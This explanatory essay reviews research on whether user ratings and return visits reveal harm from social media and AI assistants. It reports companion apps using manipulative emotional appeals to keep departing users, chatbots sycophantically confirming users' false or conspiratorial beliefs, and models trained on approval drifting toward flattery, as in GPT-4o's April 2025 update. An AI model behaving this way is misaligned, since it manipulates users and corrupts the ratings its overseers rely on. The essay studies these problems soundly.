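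Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, so the figure depends heavily on the model. On these estimates, participants used social media for about 155 minutes a day and would still choose about 107 with perfect self-control.

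People varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A defender of the platforms could reasonably treat the time these people spent as a choice.

People can also use a product too much and still be better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

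One suggested way to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones is to ask whether people choosing in advance would want to be without them. A viewer planning next week's television might set aside more time because of a good drama series, but set a limit because of autoplay. The distinction already matters in court. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

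### A platform that its users would pay to close

A student with perfect self-control might still use TikTok only because everyone she knows is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this among American college students in 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to put a price on a four-week break under different conditions:

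| What the user would give up for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account, while everyone else keeps theirs | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Her own account, when the researchers have also asked the other participating students at her university to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The accounts of all participating students at her university, including hers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

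These are averages. In all, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave.

The change from wanting money to offering it looks like a contradiction, but a little algebra explains it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to a student of using the platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it while they do. Life without the platform for anyone counts as zero. For a free product,

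price of leaving alone = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the platform's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

For TikTok, the averages are 55 and −24, so *u*(0, *X*) = −24 − 55 = −79. Using TikTok leaves the average student $24 worse off than if it didn't exist, but she keeps using it because being the only one without it would leave her $79 worse off. The calculation is rough, because closing TikTok to students at one university would leave it open to the rest of the world.

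Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can arise only if a product makes life worse for people who don't use it, and students who weren't on TikTok would indeed have paid an average of $65 to have it shut down. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that students who wanted a platform gone most often said they used it because they feared missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

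The researchers ran the same experiment with Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze to check whether the students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of watching other people stare at their phones. Users valued these apps less when the question was about everyone's access, but the value remained large and positive, so the students weren't willing to pay to get rid of every popular app.

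The exact size of the trap is less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused, so the sample probably leaned towards people who liked it less. The mass deactivation also never happened. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the university, and students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45% on average.

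The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60% would have paid to close it at their university. The result for Instagram is weaker, because the median user still wanted to be paid about $10 for everyone to leave. These results suggest that a large minority of the students sampled, and perhaps a majority of those on TikTok, were using a platform they wanted gone.

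A poll of a broader group found something similar. Willison (2025) quotes the social psychologist Jon Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch on a Harris Poll of 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27. Half wished that X had never been invented. The share was 47% for TikTok, 43% for Snapchat, 37% for Facebook and 34% for Instagram, but under 20% for Netflix, YouTube and the internet itself. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and someone may wish X had never been invented because of its effect on politics but have no complaint about her own experience using it.

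These findings complicate Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" that people do something more if it is valuable to them. Opening TikTok is valuable to the trapped student because her friends are there, yet she would pay to have it shut down. The findings also complicate the attempt to separate impulsive visits from considered ones, because she may think carefully before every visit and decide each time that she can't risk missing what her friends are discussing. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count those visits as value.

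She is more like Simmons's emigrant than Hume's sleeping passenger. She can delete the app in seconds, but she can't take her friends' conversation with her. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) similarly describes how a platform can keep people without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, as a control, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared.

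Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. The average increase in their time spent socialising could have been due to chance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, mood or broader well-being.

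In about 8% of the written answers, participants described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A participant might ask a relative for a recipe, for example, and end up having a conversation. But 42% of answers reported little or no change in the participant's social life, and about the same share reported an improvement.

Two weeks after the participants could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less than the control group. The usage records that some of them shared didn't show a significant difference, so it isn't clear that they had cut down. Facebook users changed their behaviour more clearly after their break.

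The effects are small, and the experiment needs to be replicated. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in ways that affected the result. Zhao and colleagues report similar estimates after adjusting for this. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those who value it most.

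Users can approve of a product even if it has a harmful side effect. The researchers measured loneliness, mood, social contact and work, but not whether participants thought ChatGPT had treated them badly. A woman who buys a washing machine may become lonelier because she sees less of her neighbours at the launderette, yet still think the machine is excellent. Similarly, a participant could learn that ChatGPT had made her a little lonelier and decide that the help was worth it.

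The experiment is more relevant to whether users know what they are accepting. Few people could notice such a small rise in loneliness on their own, or trace it to asking a chatbot for recipes. Like the smoker in 1955, users can't have accepted a harm they didn't know about.

Loneliness fell more when people stopped using ChatGPT if they had held an account for longer, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. A company would normally count its longest-standing users as its most satisfied. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't assign people to open accounts early, so something else about early users might explain the pattern.

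### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, can make it harder for users to leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

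On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained an emotional appeal to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika, Character.ai and Talkie in between. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none. Real users may see these appeals less often, since many leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations between real people and chatbots, only about 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye.

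To find out whether the appeals worked, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals taken from the real apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange of the same kind and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

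| The companion's reply | Time people stayed | Further messages they sent | Intention to quit, in the separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
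| It says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer, but enjoyment didn't explain why. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment about the same. Other appeals worked partly by making people angry, and some people stayed to tell the companion off. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer.

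De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one told the companion to take care of itself. The repetition is useful evidence because the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye, so the first farewell didn't show that anyone wanted to go.

A company that measured only session length would count every appeal as an improvement. If it measured return visits, it would probably drop the companion that pretends to grab people by the arm and the one that says it needs them, because both made people much more inclined to quit. That supports Kohavi and colleagues' view that customers eventually abandon a product that treats them badly.

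But the same company would probably keep using the appeal that promises one more thing. It held people longest and didn't increase their intention to quit, though they rated it more manipulative than the neutral farewell. People can apparently recognise a manipulative tactic and still plan to keep using the app. They were also no more inclined to warn others about this appeal, so perhaps they didn't mind it much. What people say they would do after reading a short exchange may differ from what they do after months with a companion they like.

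### People who say they are addicted

For some users, the difficulty of leaving extends well beyond a single conversation. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a 2026 analysis by UBC researchers, who examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to AI chatbots or feared that they were. Three patterns were common: role play in fantasy worlds, attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers.

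Some posters couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, or became anxious when they tried to quit. One wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." The company's figures would show that person as a user who had left and returned. According to UBC, Character.ai also makes it harder to delete an account by warning people who try that they will lose "the love we shared".

The posts can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose posts that described addiction. The posters had also diagnosed themselves and were willing to write about it in public. Some had cut down by taking up other hobbies, and for those attached to a chatbot, building relationships with people helped most.

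Users who want to stop using a chatbot aren't always complaining about its conduct. One user wondered why people had refused them "the kindness that a robot was offering me", and seems to have thought the chatbot behaved better than the people around them.

Temporary relief from loneliness is not enough to show that a chatbot is addictive. In Harvard's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas says that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot but don't start the next day any less lonely than before. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein replies that this pattern "suggests addictive technology". But lunch also relieves hunger only temporarily, and nobody calls it addictive for that reason. Under Allcott and colleagues' definition, Epstein would also need to show that talking to the chatbot makes people want it more later, and that they fail to cut down when they mean to.

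### From TikTok to an assistant used alone

The time limits, the offers to close TikTok and the failed attempts to quit chatbots all show a gap between what people use and what they want. The goodbye experiments show a similar gap over a minute or two. They come closest to testing whether users approve of an AI's conduct, because people judged what the companion had said to them. The ChatGPT experiment and the rise in well-being among people who left Facebook show only harm, though the lower price those people later put on Facebook suggests that they had been overvaluing it.

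The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found doesn't easily apply to someone like Ruth. If all her friends deleted their assistants, hers would plan lessons just as well. In this respect it is more like a maps app than TikTok, so the finding that students would pay to close TikTok is no reason to think she would pay to close her assistant.

Some users of AI could still be in a trap, since a trap only requires that other people's use makes abstaining worse. A student may believe that his classmates write their essays with AI and feel that he has to do the same, though he would prefer that none of them did. The loneliness results suggest another possible trap. If colleagues ask ChatGPT the questions they used to ask each other, someone who never uses it will have fewer conversations too. Zhao and colleagues followed only the people in their experiment, so they couldn't tell whether this happens.

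Self-control problems are more likely to carry over to AI, since a person can stay up too late with a product that nobody else uses. The 31% estimate doesn't carry over, because it comes from social media in 2020. People may be far less tempted by a tool they open to write a letter and then close, and more tempted by a companion that begs them to stay. Ruth probably uses her assistant for about as long as she means to when she plans lessons, but when she can't sleep, she may be more like the people who paid to have their phones cut them off.

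## Do users mark an AI down when it flatters them or takes over their judgement?

Users who feel unable to leave an assistant can still press thumbs down, which takes a second and doesn't mean losing their notes or their companion. A company could therefore hope to detect bad treatment from ratings even when users keep coming back, provided that they notice the treatment and mind it.

To test that hope, researchers must find bad conduct without asking users, then check how users rated it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations between Claude and its users. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

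### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a local forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland when endangered species live there. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

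A transcript seldom shows what a user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects:

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Moderate example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may give the user false beliefs | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
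| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | She asks it to tell her if she is a good person | She trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | She regularly asks it what to do about important matters | She hands over many decisions across her life |

Flattery belongs mostly in the first row. Where the researchers found a risk of false beliefs, the most common cause was the AI sycophantically validating what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare.

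The potential for harm can exist without any harm occurring. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness, so the potential exists even if the doctor is excellent.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

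Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Milder cases were much more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

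Some conversations showed that harm had already happened. The user had visibly adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations in the sample, and had visibly acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no such cases for value judgements in this sample. They think the true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following an assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

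### What the ratings caught and missed

Sharma and colleagues then graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up in each group with the share across all rated conversations:

| Conversations | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Above the baseline |
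| The user had visibly adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| The user had visibly made a value judgement that wasn't her own | Well below the baseline |
| The user had visibly acted against her own values | Well below the baseline |

The last row includes people who sent AI-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't theirs. These users knew something had gone wrong, and they gave lower ratings.

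Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. They rated the assistant well because they believed it had helped them discover the truth. These real ratings illustrate the problem with approval gathered after influence, because the users' changed beliefs kept them from recognising the harm.

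In the earlier invented example, approval counted against the assistant if users approved of manipulative interactions more often than of the rest, and in its favour if they approved of them less often. The thumbs data contain both patterns. When a conversation had a thumbs up, the researchers were more likely to have flagged it as having moderate or severe potential, but the user was less likely to have visibly acted against their values. A company that read only its complaints would find many of the regretted messages but few of the conspiracies.

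### How far to trust the pattern

The contrast between regret and false belief partly follows from how the researchers identified the cases, which was by looking for signs in what users wrote. One sign that a user had acted against her values was that she expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs down. One sign that a user had adopted a false belief was that she thanked the AI for opening her eyes, and people who do that are likely to press thumbs up. The contrast therefore doesn't measure how ratings respond to harm in general, but it does show that some users are both misled and pleased, and that their ratings don't reveal that they were misled.

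This problem affects the finding about potential less, because the grades depended mainly on how much the AI validated the user and how much judgement the user handed over. But Sharma and colleagues had no record of how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applied to a whole conversation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

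The subject of the conversation doesn't explain the result, since the same pattern appeared across subjects. Timing might explain part of it. Flagged conversations became more common from around June 2025, so if users also rated newer models higher in general, flagged conversations would look more popular than they were.

Some of the high ratings may also be deserved. A woman who asks for help with a difficult text to her sister, and gets a good draft, has received what she asked for and knows what the assistant did. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't treat deference as bad in itself. In most flagged conversations of all three kinds, users actively sought what the AI gave them.

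This defence works better for actions than for beliefs. The woman with the text message can read it before she sends it. But a man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him wants to know the truth, and if the assistant merely confirms his suspicion, he can't tell from its answer whether the suspicion is true.

### Whether a preference model rewards the same answers

Many companies train a preference model on human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer, and can then use it to guide an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model favoured disempowering answers.

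The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. For each one, they collected 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model labelled each answer as disempowering or not. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The larger N is, the more the preference model's scores affect the result.

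Suppose 40% of the answers are disempowering (an invented figure). With N = 4, a preference model that always ranked such answers below the others would select one only when all four were disempowering, or 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time. A model that always ranked them above the others would select one whenever at least one of the four was disempowering, or 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time. If the model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would select one 40% of the time.

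The real preference model, much like the indifferent one, didn't substantially raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't reflect the preference for disempowering answers that appeared in users' thumbs ratings. But it didn't correct for that preference either. The labels were also unreliable. Two answers with identical advice sometimes received different labels only because one added that the user knew best.

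### Advice about a quarrel

Experiments can provide the comparison that the thumbs data lack by randomly assigning people a flattering or a franker assistant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the flattering one gave these answers:

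| What people were asked | Difference with the flattering version |
|---|---|
| How good its responses were | 9% higher |
| How far they trusted its competence | 8% higher |
| How far they trusted its integrity | 9% higher |
| How likely they were to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| How far they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| How willing they were to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

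The flattering version changed people's view of the quarrel, and they rated it higher. But nobody checked who had been in the wrong. The other version condemned every user, so a user who had behaved well would have been right to mark it down. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took "neutral" answers as agreement.

Their other two experiments partly avoid this problem. In these, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either agreed with the community or took their side, and they rated it higher if it took their side. The supportive reply also made them less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who read it did so, compared with 75% of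 those who read the critical reply.

Few participants seem to have thought the AI was flattering them. They often described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often for the sycophantic AI as for the critical one. If they didn't notice the flattery, they gave high ratings to advice they wrongly believed was impartial.

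### Feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a fairer comparison. Their neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to agree with people, a second step removed any remaining affirming language. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in total.

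In one of these, 500 people each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each of three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI as the one they would most like to keep talking to, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

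These users arguably preferred the agreeable AI's company without mistaking it for the better adviser. A thumbs up doesn't distinguish between enjoying an AI's company and valuing its advice, so a company would be wrong to read it as praise for the advice.

The distinction was less clear in the longest study, in which 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three AIs or to a group that used none. Those assigned an AI discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, felt better afterwards, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks.

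Over the same period, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the reduction in satisfaction.

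Ibrahim and colleagues infer that effortless understanding can raise the standard by which people judge their friends. If they are right, the assistant had begun to raise its users' standards within three weeks, which made it look better by comparison. To mark it down for this, a user would have had to trace a slight disappointment with her friends back to a chatbot she liked. However, the effect was small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory before the study began.

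In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they also found that a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person in a quarrel more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result suggests that some of the difference they found may have come from the AI that condemned people.

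### More flattery didn't win better ratings

If people reward agreement, a company might expect them to reward more of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. Two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. The researchers first measured how each behaved when a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer, and how often it told both sides of the same dispute that they weren't to blame:

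| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Disputes in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version, which was the best at keeping to the truth, below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI.

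However, neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the baseline. Only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a small difference, but there was no sign that people keep rewarding extra flattery. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic and may have given users as much agreement as they wanted. On this evidence, a company that followed its ratings would have a reason to avoid the objective version but no clear reason to make the baseline more flattering.

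Naveed and Fain don't claim that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, and their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as how much it agreed. People may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them. If so, a company could raise the assistant's ratings by making it more polite, without making it less accurate.

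In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbour. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Flattery doesn't always leave the user worse off, at least when the task is easy.

### Noticing flattery and minding it

Users can recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated how sycophantic different chatbots were. The average ratings for the more and less sycophantic bots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of people who rated a more sycophantic bot would have scored it above the average for the less sycophantic bots.

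That seems to conflict with the participants' description of a flattering AI as objective, but the questions were different. A person thinking about her quarrel may not consider whether the chatbot is agreeing with her too readily until someone asks, and a thumbs-up button doesn't prompt her to consider it.

Other users notice flattery without being asked about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among ChatGPT users. In about 1.3% of them, users reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust. One complained, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others welcomed the validation, and some used ChatGPT for therapeutic support. Users who knowingly welcome flattery come closer to endorsing it than people who don't know they are being flattered. Similarly, some people found a companion app's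 plea for them to stay manipulative but still planned to keep using the app.

### What would users have done instead?

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that research of this kind often makes the wrong comparison. He says that to find out whether a flattering chatbot harms people, researchers must compare it with what people would otherwise have done. Without the chatbot, someone who has quarrelled with her sister might have called a friend, who could well have taken her side more firmly than any chatbot. She would probably not have consulted an AI instructed to condemn her.

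Tappin mainly criticises the work by Cheng and colleagues. Their claim that AI models affirm people's actions 49% more often than humans do rests on replies from Reddit users and advice columnists, who don't know the person asking and have no friendship to protect. Tappin argues that nobody has shown that friends flatter less than chatbots, not that they flatter more.

One of Cheng and colleagues' own results supports him. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed their judgement equally either way. A flattering friend could therefore do as much damage as a flattering chatbot, and if most people have such friends, the chatbot may not be making their quarrels any worse.

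The objection also applies, less forcefully, to the three-week study. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but that group completed only the opening and closing surveys, and the drop in social satisfaction is relative to people who used a neutral AI. That comparison doesn't show that the sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been without AI. Some of the conspiracy believers in the Claude data might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

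Tappin's argument leaves the findings about ratings largely intact, because a chatbot could do less harm than a friend and its users' ratings might still not reveal the harm it does. Similarly, customers may be right to keep using a garage that overcharges them by 10% if it is still the cheapest in town, but their five-star reviews don't show that its bills are honest.

His point does affect what a good rating means, because people judge an assistant against the alternatives they know. If Ruth's friends praise everything she does, an assistant that questions one lesson plan in ten may seem frank to her. She could sincerely give it a thumbs up for candour even while it tells her much less than a good colleague would.

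## Is approval still informative once it decides which model is trained or released?

Ruth's thumbs up may also affect how her assistant behaves next year. Companies use ratings and return visits to train new versions of an assistant and to choose which version to release. Once they do, a high score becomes weaker evidence that a version is good, because the company has been selecting for whatever raises the score.

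Suppose a version's score is the sum of two things, the quality of its advice and the appeal of its flattery. They vary independently from version to version, and each follows a bell curve. If one version scores above the average, the share of its lead that comes from better advice is, on average,

quality's share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of flattery)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. At first, the versions differ mainly in quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points for quality and 1 for flattery. Quality's share is then 25 ÷ 26, so a version that leads by 10 points owes about 9.6 of them to better advice.

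Now the company trains versions to raise their scores, and flattery is easier to add than good judgement. The standard deviation of flattery grows to 10 points, and quality's share of the variance falls to 25 ÷ 125, so a 10-point lead now reflects only 2 points of better advice. Users rate the same way as before, but the versions have changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

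In this example, the winning version is still slightly better than average. It could easily be worse than average if flattery comes at the expense of good advice, as it does whenever a user's plan is bad.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a company trains a model on human preferences. The company trains the assistant to give answers that score highly on a reward model, another name for a preference model, while keeping it fairly close to the original model. In an idealised version of this process, the chance of each answer after training is proportional to

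original chance × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the company pushes for reward.

Say a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. The reward model gives agreeing answers 1.2 and correcting answers 1.0. With these invented figures, the rate of agreement rises quickly as the company pushes harder:

| Pressure for reward (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
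|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

People's preference for agreement is equally slight in every row. Shapira and colleagues stress that training amplifies such a bias but doesn't create it. If the two rewards had been swapped, the same process would have made the model more truthful. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief originally changes little. For example, if it agreed 0.1% of the time, a β of 10 raises that to only 0.7%.

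When a company optimizes a model strongly for approval, it can't rely on average rewards to predict whether the model will agree with users more. Even if agreeing answers score lower on average, a few that people rate very highly can dominate the result. The same is true of best-of-N sampling.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. But the bias isn't inevitable, since the Anthropic preference model described in the last section neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, but to do this a company needs a way to recognise agreement that doesn't depend on how much people liked the answer.

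### A chatbot trained on hearts

Meta tried this kind of training on real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Meta's Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives two reasons for using hearts. Paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about, and users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

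The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then tested it on ten past versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to win hearts. Its predictions closely tracked changes in the real rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. Hearts and helpfulness also tended to go together. From these results, a company could reasonably conclude that it had a good measure of how well its chatbot served people.

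Next, the researchers trained new versions of a large model, Llama3-70B, with the predicted hearts as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. But both versions did worse on safety than the baseline, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly".

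When the researchers trained the model too strongly to earn heart reactions, it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users had often given a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the model learned to say goodbye.

Han and colleagues recommend using the predictions to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside other checks, because on their own the predictions mainly capture a positive tone. They don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly. Helpfulness may also have dropped simply because devoting more of the model's training to earning hearts left less for helpfulness, rather than because users like cheerfulness.

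### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says it normally combines several reward signals in training, covering such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For its April 2025 update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

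The offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, so the only warning came from the expert testers who found the model slightly off. Some of them were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the figures over the testers' impressions.

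OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company says it was clear by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

The New York Times investigation of November 2025, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, gives return visits a larger role than OpenAI's own account does. OpenAI's post mentions "usage patterns" only as one of the things its A/B tests measure. The newspaper, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at the company. It also reports that daily returns had helped HH, the version OpenAI released, stand out in the A/B test.

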